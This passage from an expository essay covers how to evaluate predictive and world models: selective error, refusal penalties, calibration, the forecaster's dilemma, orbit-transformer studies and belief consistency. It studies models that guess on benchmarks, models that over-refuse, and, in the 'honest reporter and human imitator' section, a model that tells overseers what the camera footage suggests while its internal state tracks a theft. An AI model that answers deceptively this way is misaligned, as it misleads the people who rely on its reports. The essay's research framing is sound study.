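| Errors overall | 141 (14.1%) | 72 (7.2%) |

Model A has half the selective error of model B, yet B makes about half as many errors overall as A. The selective errors are not directly comparable because they come from different cases. B may have made most of its 57 errors on cases that A's regime excludes. If it made 40 of them on those cases, it made only 17 on the cases in both regimes, and A could have made more than that on the same cases. A tester who has the individual results should also compare the models on the cases they share.

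Which model is better for a user depends on what happens to the unscored cases. An engineer might measure them by hand, or a slow physics simulation might take over. If handling each unscored case is as bad for the user as *c* errors, the total, counted in errors, is 21 + 300*c* for A and 57 + 50*c* for B. A is therefore better when *c* is below 0.144, and B is better when it is above. For example, the totals are 51 for A and 62 for B at *c* = 0.1, and 111 and 72 at *c* = 0.3. If people use the unscored predictions anyway, the total is all the errors each model makes, which is 141 for A and 72 for B.

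The measure proposed by Traub and colleagues doesn't settle this comparison, because it also assigns no penalty to a refusal. At these two boundaries it gives 2.1 percent for A and 5.7 percent for B.

### Models that choose when to answer

The model, rather than the tester, can also set the boundary by refusing to answer some questions. The penalty for refusing then determines when it should answer. C. K. Chow studied this problem in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, a model that can calculate its chance of being wrong should refuse whenever that chance exceeds the penalty for refusing, measured in errors. If a refusal counts as 0.144 errors, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 85.6 percent.

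*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this approach with setting a target error and maximising coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a target because costs are often hard to state. In their example, an autopilot can hand control back to the driver, and it is not obvious how many wrong decisions one handover is worth.

Tests of factual knowledge often penalize wrong answers too little. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks for language models give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can't lower the score, so guessing is always the best strategy. When they asked one model three times for a person's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time.

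One proposal is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question, award 1 point for a correct answer, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9.

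Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under the usual marking, guessing raises its expected score from 60 to 64. With a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points. Guessing still adds 4 correct answers on average, but the 36 wrong ones lower the expected score to −44.

Another common response is to report accuracy only on the questions a model attempted, which is one minus its selective error. This removes the reward for guessing but encourages models to abstain too often. A model that answers only one easy question can score 100 percent, whereas the penalty scheme would give it one point.

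*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 15,000 questions. Half the questions have an answer, and a model should refuse the other half, for example because they rest on a false premise. The first two columns below are calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Correct when attempted | Other questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
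| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 77% | 80% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash are equally accurate on the answerable questions they attempt, but Sonnet attempts more of them and Gemini refuses more of the unanswerable ones. Accuracy on attempted questions also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If answers to the unanswerable half count as errors, accuracy drops to 56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66 percent for Sonnet and 72 percent for Gemini. These results are for models without extended reasoning. When Lei and colleagues turned reasoning on for GPT-5.6 Luna, its share of correct answers to answerable questions rose from 61 to 77 percent at the highest setting, but its refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell from 79 to 63 percent.

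Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Lei and colleagues give each question its own penalty *L* for a wrong answer, and a penalty *C* for a needless refusal. A model should then answer an answerable question if its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 9, the threshold is 90 percent when *C* is 0 and 70 percent when *C* is 2. When *C* is 0, the rule is the same as Kalai and colleagues'. The benchmark's penalties are less precise than the formula makes them look, because they are based on language models' comparisons of questions in groups of four, and people checked only a selection.

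### Calibration and proper scoring rules

All these rules require accurate estimates of the model's chance of being right. Suppose a model reports 90 percent confidence on questions it gets right only 70 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.75, it will answer them and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct.

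Calibration is separate from ranking. If a tester halves all of a model's confidence scores, their order and the risk-coverage curve stay the same, but the scores no longer work as probabilities. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence for every answer is calibrated, but its scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. *ShiftGuard* (2026) therefore reports calibration and ranking separately. One of its calibration measures sorts predictions into 15 confidence bands and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct predictions.

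A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. The Brier score is a common example. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, its penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. When the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so misreporting can only make the expected score worse. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper.

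The Brier score measures both a forecaster's calibration and its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so it suits a model whose probabilities people will use directly. If they only need to know which predictions to accept, the curve is more informative, because a good Brier score can come from either quality.

### The forecaster's dilemma

A proper scoring rule stops being proper if the tester chooses the cases by their outcomes. Suppose that on certain summer days the temperature reaches 40 degrees with probability 0.1 and 30 degrees otherwise. An honest forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of 40 degrees every time, and an alarmist gives 100 percent. Over many such days, the honest forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.09 and the alarmist's is 0.9. But if the tester scores only the days that reached 40 degrees, the honest forecaster's penalty is 0.81 and the alarmist's is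 zero.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem and shows that it can affect even the best possible forecast. In its simulations, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part exactly, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecast and 6.96 for the extremist's. Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's error is lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Very high outcomes are usually partly due to chance, which no forecaster can predict, so the perfect forecast tends to be too low in these cases. When the outcome is 2, for example, it averages only 0.67.

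The dilemma arises easily because people ask about forecasts after something has gone wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop where people ask whether the forecast was good only after strawberries sell out by midday.

Giving extreme outcomes extra weight has the same effect in a milder form. If days that reach 40 degrees count ten times as much as others, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10 percent gets the best expected score by reporting 53 percent. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that include every case but evaluate only the part of the forecast that matters, such as the probability of exceeding each temperature above some threshold. In their simulation, these scores ranked the perfect forecast first again. They also found that unweighted scores were often at least as good at detecting which of two forecasts was better.

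Honest forecasts remain optimal when the tester chooses which cases to score using only the inputs, by a rule fixed beforehand. If the tester scores only mornings with a certain pressure pattern, 40 degrees still follows on one in ten of them, and the honest forecaster still scores best on average. Because *g*(*x*) doesn't depend on the outcome, the best report for each scored input is the same as it would be without selection. Outside the regime, however, the report doesn't affect the score, so training on that score doesn't reward a model for honest predictions there.

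A tester can also select cases by the forecast, for example to see how often 40 degrees follows when a model predicts it. Lerch and colleagues consider this unproblematic for checking calibration. But a forecaster who knows the rule could avoid being scored by predicting something milder, so the tester should also count the hot days that the model did not predict. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared models on record-breaking weather selected by outcome, then checked the result by selecting cases by forecast, and reached the same conclusion.

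### Forecasters that speak only on some rounds

When several models each have their own regime, a method for combining them should not penalise a model for making no prediction. Learning theorists call such models *sleeping experts*. An expert is awake on the rounds when it gives a probability and asleep on the rest. Yoav Freund and colleagues showed in 1997 how to combine the experts so that the combined prediction does almost as well as any single expert on the rounds when that expert was awake.

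For the logarithmic score, the method starts each of *N* experts with a weight of 1/*N*. The combined forecast is the average of the awake experts' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. After the outcome, the method multiplies each awake expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the outcome, divided by the combined forecast's probability for it. Sleeping experts keep their weights. The total weight stays at 1, so no expert's weight can grow by more than a factor of *N*. Taking logarithms shows that, over the rounds when an expert was awake, the combined forecast's total penalty can exceed that expert's by at most ln *N*.

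With eight experts, ln *N* is about 2.1. If an expert was awake for 1,000 rounds, the combined forecast was worse than that expert's by at most 0.002 per round on average. If it was awake for only ten, the difference could be 0.2 per round, so the guarantee is weak for models with little coverage. It also doesn't cover rounds when every expert is asleep. The guarantee holds however the outcomes arise, as long as each expert's status, awake or asleep, is fixed before the outcome is known.

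Vanessa Kosoy's theory of *incomplete models* takes a different approach to events that a model doesn't predict. A standard probabilistic model gives a probability to every possible course of events, while an incomplete model corresponds to a set of probability distributions that all agree with its predictions. For example, if a model predicts temperatures only on dry days, the set contains every distribution that matches those predictions, whatever probabilities it gives to temperatures on wet days.

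In ordinary Bayesian learning, where models gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted the data, this forecaster would have to invent probabilities for wet days, and bad ones could sharply reduce its weight even if its dry-day predictions were perfect. Kosoy showed that a forecaster can start with a countable list of incomplete models and, if one of them is true, eventually make predictions that agree with it. The result applies in the long run, so a tester can't use it to score 1,000 cases. But it makes precise the idea from the pendulum example that an output outside the regime might express no belief. For that to hold, the model's specification has to state where it makes no prediction, because otherwise a network that returns a trajectory for 90 degrees has made a prediction there.

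### Small pockets of failure

Selective error is an average, so, like the conformal guarantee, it can be low even when the model fails badly on some kinds of cases. Suppose all 21 of model A's scored errors occurred in 30 cases that began with an object near the left edge of the table. The average error is still 3 percent, but it is 70 percent for those cases and zero for the rest. If such cases were rarer, a random test set might contain none of them.

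BasinLens, the search method from *Where World Models Break*, searches valid inputs for such places. In the main experiment, a world model predicts what happens as an agent pushes a block towards a goal. An input consists of ordinary settings, such as the starting positions of the agent and the block. The researchers run the model and the simulator on an input with several random seeds and average the largest prediction errors.

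BasinLens can test only a small number of inputs, so it uses the results so far to decide what to test next. A statistical model estimates the error for each untested input and the uncertainty of that estimate, and BasinLens proposes inputs where either is high. It also proposes variations of the worst inputs found so far, changing one setting at a time, such as the agent's starting position. It then ranks both groups together and tests the most promising inputs.

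The researchers ran the search 64 times on a library of 12,016 inputs, with 64 tests per run. BasinLens found an input whose error exceeded a fixed threshold in 54.7 percent of runs, compared with 40.6 percent for a standard search that used only the statistical model and 10.9 percent for random testing. The advantage over random testing is clear, but the difference between the two guided searches could be due to chance (*p* = 0.061). The random-testing result suggests that only about 20 of the 12,016 inputs were above the threshold, few enough for an ordinary test to miss easily. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven successful runs.

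A search for the largest errors will also pick up inputs that scored badly by chance, so the researchers retested the inputs they found on fresh random seeds. In a smaller library, 24 inputs had an average error score of 1.31 on retesting, compared with 1.19 for the default starting position. The failures were therefore repeatable, but not much worse than the default. The difference was larger in a test of neighbouring inputs, for which the researchers took the eight worst inputs in a third library and moved one setting at a time to an adjacent value. The average error score in these neighbourhoods was 1.25, compared with 0.61 around inputs with middling scores and 0.55 around random ones. The errors therefore came from whole regions of the input space, which a tester can describe and look for again.

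In another simulated task, an agent moves between two rooms. Changing only its starting position, to another valid one, raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. BasinLens helped most in finding such cases when inputs had several distinct settings that interact, but random testing or the standard search did better on sequences of actions in Atari games.

The failures found this way have no known frequency, so a tester can't add them to the selective error. The tester can instead report the worst region beside that error, with the region's boundaries and the number of tests it took to find. The tester can also redraw the regime to exclude that region, but this lowers coverage and requires a fresh set of test cases.

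## If the predictions are reliable, are the model's beliefs about hidden states and laws true?

The model's beliefs may be true, but accurate predictions don't prove it, because different hidden structures can produce the same observations. The motion of a frictionless pendulum depends on gravity and rod length only through their ratio. A one-metre pendulum on Earth and a 16.5-centimetre one on the Moon, released from the same angle, pass through the same angles at the same times. The mass of the weight has no effect. A network could predict every angle perfectly and still be wrong about gravity, rod length and mass.

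If two hidden structures give every observation in the reliable regime the same probability, we can't tell which is true from any test set in that regime, however large. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*. A better scoring rule doesn't help, because a score depends only on the predictions and the outcomes, so both structures get the same score.

Choosing between them requires information beyond those predictions. It can come from background knowledge, such as the fact that the pendulum is on Earth, or from an intervention. For example, adding 10 centimetres to each rod makes a swing take about 5 percent longer on Earth and 27 percent longer on the Moon.

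### Scenes that look alike

In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes, each with versions that look nearly the same but differ in a hidden property. In one scene, a ball rolls down a ramp into a small tower of blocks, which may be as dense as wood or as steel. In another, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall along the same path each time, and the wall slides or tips over depending on the floor's friction and the height of the contact. In a third, the robot pours a liquid that may be as thin as water or as thick as honey, so the right pouring time varies.

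They tested three kinds of model on such scenes. Models that answer questions about images named the relevant physical effects but wrongly predicted outcomes that depend on a threshold, such as whether something falls over. Video generators produced coherent footage that broke the rules of contact or fluid motion. Models that predict the effects of actions in a compressed internal state led to plans that looked plausible but were physically infeasible.

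No model can fairly be expected to tell wood from steel if the picture doesn't show the difference. In that case, it should give a probability for each outcome rather than a single confident answer. Thorpe and colleagues recommend that a model estimate the hidden property, keep several values open or gather more information. They also accept that a model could recover the true dynamics from varied interventions, full access to the state or strong prior knowledge. They therefore argue against relying on passive observation, but leave open what a model could learn in other ways.

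*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an intervention test, in which the tester picks two actions whose real effects differ and checks whether the model predicts that difference. This turns a claim about a hidden property into predictions the tester can score. The result applies only to the property and intervention tested, so passing a friction test is little evidence that the model also represents density.

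### The inductive bias probe

The language model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan failed a test of this kind when Vafa, Chen and colleagues closed some streets (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). They also examined the street map that the model's directions implied, which had many nonexistent streets, some connecting distant intersections, according to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*.

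That study examined a finished model on a single task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead studied how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. The examples always fit many generalisations, and a learning system's tendency to learn some of these rather than others is its *inductive bias*. A model that has learned to track the true state of its environment should tend to learn generalisations that depend on that state.

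One of their tests uses an agent that starts at position 1 on a short line and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 100 labelled sequences, and looked at how it labelled other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels, starting each time from a fresh copy of the model.

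The examples may not settle the label of every state, so the probe measures whether the model's answers follow the state, rather than whether they are correct. Let φ(*x*) be the state that a sequence *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) the fine-tuned model's label for it. The probe uses two measures:

- R-IB, for respecting state, is the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′). Sequences that lead to the same state should get the same answer.
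- D-IB, for distinguishing state, is the probability that *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′). Sequences that lead to different states should, over many sets of labels, often get different answers.

A tester needs both R-IB and D-IB, because a model that gives every sequence the same label scores perfectly on R-IB but fails on D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

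### Lines and game boards

They applied the probe to lines of up to five positions and to the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. Five types of model learned to predict the next move from records of moves. Their top prediction was always a legal move on the five-position line and was legal at least 99 percent of the time in Othello. The table compares three of these types with networks of the same design that were fine-tuned without any earlier training.

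| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Training on moves clearly improved the scores on the line, although they fell as the line got longer. But in Othello, training on 20 million games did not change the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB, so the transformer became more likely to treat different boards as the same.

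Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards by the moves they allow. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and a model that only has to predict a legal move can ignore the difference. The results fit this explanation. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. All five types of model had a higher D-IB when the legal moves differed. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one.

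The models had nevertheless learned something useful about the board. In a separate test of which colour had more pieces, the transformer trained on games was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an untrained one. Models that did better on the probe also tended to do better on such tasks, but a correlation across only five models is weak evidence.

### Orbits without gravity

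In the best-known part of the study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. In new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

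In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers used a version of the probe for continuous outputs, fine-tuning the models on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The fine-tuned models often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

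They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. When they gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they ran a symbolic regression (an automated search for a formula that fits data) on five samples of the model's predictions. The search returned five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five didn't involve distance.

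Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that bases each prediction on the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from the program's predictions all five times, so the search method did not cause the failure.

Nobody could work out the force from the orbits alone, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. Even perfect predictions of the orbits don't require that mass. The larger test allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system among the examples. Because the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the model only had to infer how the force changes with distance, but it failed to do so.

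The researchers also gave three general language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets and ten true forces for each, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor, and none followed Newton's law. This was a small experiment with models from the first half of 2025, so it is not good evidence about current ones.

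The orbit transformer result is strong evidence that excellent predictions don't guarantee that a model will generalise according to the true law, but weaker evidence about what information the network contained before fine-tuning. Both replies to the study concern this difference.

### Built-in assumptions and the law a model learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. The best linear readout of position from its codes had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit. A circular orbit looked like a fuzzy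 cloud in these codes, so the model lacked the precise distances it needed to compute a force that depends on distance.

In a simpler one-dimensional task, doubling the number of bins made the shortfall in R² for this map of space about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the training data cut it by a little more than half. Using continuous coordinates avoided this problem, but small errors then built up, and the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the inputs during training fixed this. With the right amount of noise, the continuous version predicted better than the version with bins at every amount of training data tested.

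Even then the model did not represent forces precisely. That required a change to its *context length*, the number of past positions it could see. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *a*(*t*) is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration to do well. One that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

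Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of quantity in the internal activations of models with different context lengths. The table gives the R² of the best linear readout.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model with the longer context also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A tester who chose the better predictor would therefore choose the model that represents the force less precisely.

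This is a good explanation of why the original transformer might have struggled, but it only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues measured whether a linear readout can recover the force from the network, but didn't fine-tune their models on new tasks to see whether they generalise by Newton's law. Their task was also easier, since every planet orbited a sun of the same mass. In the original data the sun's mass varied, and inferring it takes at least three positions, because the mass affects how sharply a planet with a given position and speed curves. The two-position remedy would therefore not work on that data without another source of information about the mass.

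### Can the test destroy what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the fine-tuning because it changes the network's weights, so a failure afterwards may come from that change rather than from anything missing beforehand. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, training only a linear readout, a fixed weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to give the force. They tested the readout on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the original training data.

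| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear readout of the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The readout of the network recovered the force much better than the control, the same kind of readout applied to the raw inputs, so the network must have done part of the computation of the force.

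Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Activations there became less informative about a planet's speed and distance but stayed equally informative about mass. They attribute this to the fine-tuning examples, which all came from our solar system and so had a sun of the same mass. A network can do well on such narrow data without keeping all the information required for other systems. They describe the speed and distance information as erased, but the correlations fell by only about 0.15, so "weakened" would be more accurate.

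Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error. In a simulated supernova, every network tested predicted poorly, and the readout of the unchanged network had a correlation of about 0.2 with the gas's internal energy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. A tester who saw only the second figure would conclude that the network had learned the physics in its original training, when it had learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

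Two of their other gas simulations support the readout method, but less strongly than they suggest. In one, the readout led to the formula *E* ≈ 1.48*P* for energy and pressure, close to the true 1.5*P*. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the readout could recover a multiple of it even if the network hadn't discovered a law.

The paper shows that a failure after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a network never contained the relevant information. But narrow data explains only part of what Vafa and colleagues found. The five wrong force laws came from their larger test, in which the sun's mass varied widely, and their 100 small data sets also included many different solar systems. Internò and colleagues' formula was not quite Newton's law either, because it added an extra term to 1/*r*².

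The remaining disagreement is about what it means for a model to have learned a law. A readout is trained on the true forces, so it can extract information that the network never uses. For this reason, Vafa and colleagues prefer a probe that tests what a model does with a new task. The results are compatible if the transformer contained much of the information needed to compute forces but didn't use it when it had to generalise from a few examples. The readout matters most to someone who wants to extract physics from a network, and the probe to someone who plans to fine-tune the network for a new purpose.

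### Whether a language model has one set of beliefs

A language model can write its account of a situation as a program that people can read. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested five language models this way, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 134 programs for simple games that ran correctly, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the median was 0.18, and the models added structure that didn't belong more often than they left something out. A model can therefore pass the basic check of writing a program that runs while describing the wrong game. This doesn't show that wrong structures predict as well as right ones, because a program can run without predicting well.

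Such a program is also only one answer to one request, and the model might give a different account if asked another way. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning workshop, studied whether GPT-4o's answers are consistent by looking at its mistakes. Correct answers are poor evidence that the model is drawing on a single belief, because two sources of information will agree whenever both are right. But a single false belief should produce matching errors wherever it is relevant. If a model believes that Oslo is south of Copenhagen, it should make the same mistake when someone asks for the two latitudes or plans a flight between the cities.

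GPT-4o made the same mistakes when the researchers reworded or translated a question, but its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. Wolfram and Schein conclude that its answers may not reflect a single world model. GPT-4o is an old model, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar problem in a range of language models. Changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could make their answers more or less accurate, even though the problem still required the same knowledge. People were similarly inconsistent on the same problems. If this inconsistency means that a language model has no beliefs, it would be hard to say that people have any. A more modest conclusion is that both have beliefs that depend partly on how they are asked.

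Suppose a tester asks about 100 facts in two very different ways, and the model gets 80 percent right each time. If the model has one set of beliefs, it could get the same 80 facts right both times and the same 20 wrong. If its two sets of answers are unrelated, it will get about 64 facts right both times, about 32 right only once, and about 4 wrong both times. The average score is the same, but in the second case there is no single answer to whether the model believes the facts it got right only once. The tester should therefore report how often the answers agree as well as how often they are right.

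Agreement alone is not evidence of truth. In medical tests, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how consistently models applied a concept with how vulnerable they were to mistakes involving it. Among models with similar benchmark scores, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable. Within a single model, however, consistency on a particular concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

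### The honest reporter and the human imitator

Even a model with one consistent and accurate set of beliefs might not report them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described why training a model to report its beliefs is hard, a problem he and his colleagues call *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Suppose a world model predicts what a museum's security camera will show, and its internal state also tracks what is happening in the gallery. A thief takes a painting and leaves a photograph of it in its place. The camera can't show the difference, but the model's internal state represents the theft. A guard who sees only the footage asks whether the painting is still there.

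An *honest reporter* translates the model's internal state into terms that the guard understands, and answers no. A *human imitator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and answers yes. On an ordinary day, when the footage leads people to the truth, the two give the same answer. If people train the system by rewarding the answers they judge correct, they will reward both equally on ordinary days. When the footage fools them, they will reward the imitator and penalise the reporter.

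This is another case of underdetermination, but here the uncertainty is about how the system produces its answers. The underlying world model may be identical in both cases and may predict every frame of the footage correctly.

The imitator might also be easier to learn. A reporter has to translate the model's concepts into human ones, which could be very complicated. For example, a model might track individual bacteria, while the person asking thinks only about whether someone is ill. An imitator needs no such translation because it only has to predict what people will see and what they will conclude from it. But the argument is uncertain, because learning how people reason may be at least as hard, and a good translation might be simple.

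More sensors would expose more deceptions, but an imitator could then learn to answer as a guard with more sensors would. Researchers could also require that small changes in the situation produce sensible changes in the answers. If someone moves the camera until the edge of the photograph is visible, the imitator's answer switches from yes to no, even though nothing has happened to the painting. But to use this requirement in training, researchers would need to know which changes in the model's internal state correspond to moving a camera, which is part of the translation they are trying to learn.

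### Where the model predicts well and where people can check

The reliable regime is therefore different from the set of cases where people can check a claim. The pendulum network may predict a swing from 90 degrees badly, but anyone can film the swing and see the error. A robot's model may predict to the millimetre how far a box will slide, but without a scale, nobody can check its estimate that the box weighs 300 grams.

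A tester can score claims about hidden quantities only where someone can check them. Whether the score also applies elsewhere depends on how the model produces its claims, and good predictions don't show that. Suppose people train the robot's model to state weights by rewarding answers that match their own estimates by eye, which are about right for ordinary boxes. A hollow box that looks solid may be familiar to the part of the model that predicts motion but out of distribution for the part that states weights, because the people's estimates were right for nearly every box in training.

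The tester should therefore look for cases where the truth is known but appearances are misleading. For example, the tester could weigh a set of hollow boxes and keep the results out of the training data. A model that reports what its internal state contains would give the true weights if they are represented there, while a model that imitates human answers would give the weights people would guess. The tester can also compare the model's claims with its predictions. If it states that a box weighs five kilograms but predicts that a gentle push will send it across the table, the claim and the prediction are inconsistent unless the table is unusually slippery.

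A wrong answer about a hollow box doesn't prove that the model is an imitator, because its internal state may not represent the box's weight. A right answer is encouraging only for the kinds of misleading appearance that the tester thought to include.

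## How is performance outside the regime measured?

A tester who weighs hollow boxes that look solid is deliberately testing outside the training distribution. Test inputs can differ from the training data in several ways, and a model that handles one may fail at another, so a test result means little unless the tester explains how the inputs differ.

### Four ways to leave the training distribution

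The mildest change is in the proportions of familiar inputs. Suppose nine in ten of the pendulum network's training swings started below 10 degrees and the rest between 10 and 20, while a user's swings have the reverse proportions. If the average error is 0.2 degrees on the narrower swings and 1 degree on the wider ones, the overall average is 0.28 degrees with the training proportions and 0.92 degrees with the user's. The tester can calculate this from existing recordings if each group has enough test cases to estimate its error. The calculation fails if the user's swings also differ from the test swings within a group, for example if they nearly all start at 19 degrees.

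Inputs can also have values beyond the training range, such as a 60-degree swing. A tester can wait for such cases to occur, or can remove the most extreme cases from the training data and retrain the model. Waiting tests the model in use, but extremes are rare and the tester can't choose them. Retraining gives the tester control, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model, and the result strictly applies only to the retrained version.

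In a new combination, each variable stays within its familiar range but the values have not occurred together, like a weight moving at top speed at 20 degrees. Testers can withhold these cases too. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* with StormGen, a model that generates the rest of a Texas rainstorm from its first hours. They drew a boundary around the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, and removed all 96 storm sequences beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld sequence. For a typical withheld storm, 34 percent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity, and this share didn't steadily fall as the storms got more severe. However, the researchers instructed the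 model to generate an extreme storm each time, so the test shows that it can produce realistic storms of unfamiliar severity, but not that it can forecast which storms will become severe.

The law itself can also change, so that the same input leads to a different outcome, as with the lengthened pendulum rod. Testers create this case by changing a hidden property while keeping the visible inputs within their usual range.

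Researchers can't change the real climate to test a model, so they compare its predictions with a physics-based simulation. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested several AI models on versions of a 2017 storm set in past and future climates. Within 24 hours, two of the models, AFNO and especially SFNO, had lost almost all of the future-climate effect that the simulation produced. These are old models. The laws of physics are the same in every climate, but a change in greenhouse gas levels can act like a change in those laws for a model that doesn't take the levels as an input. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) distinguishes forecasting rare weather from predicting the response to conditions nobody has observed, such as new greenhouse gas levels. Good performance on the first task is little evidence that a model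 will do well on the second.

### Detecting an unfamiliar input

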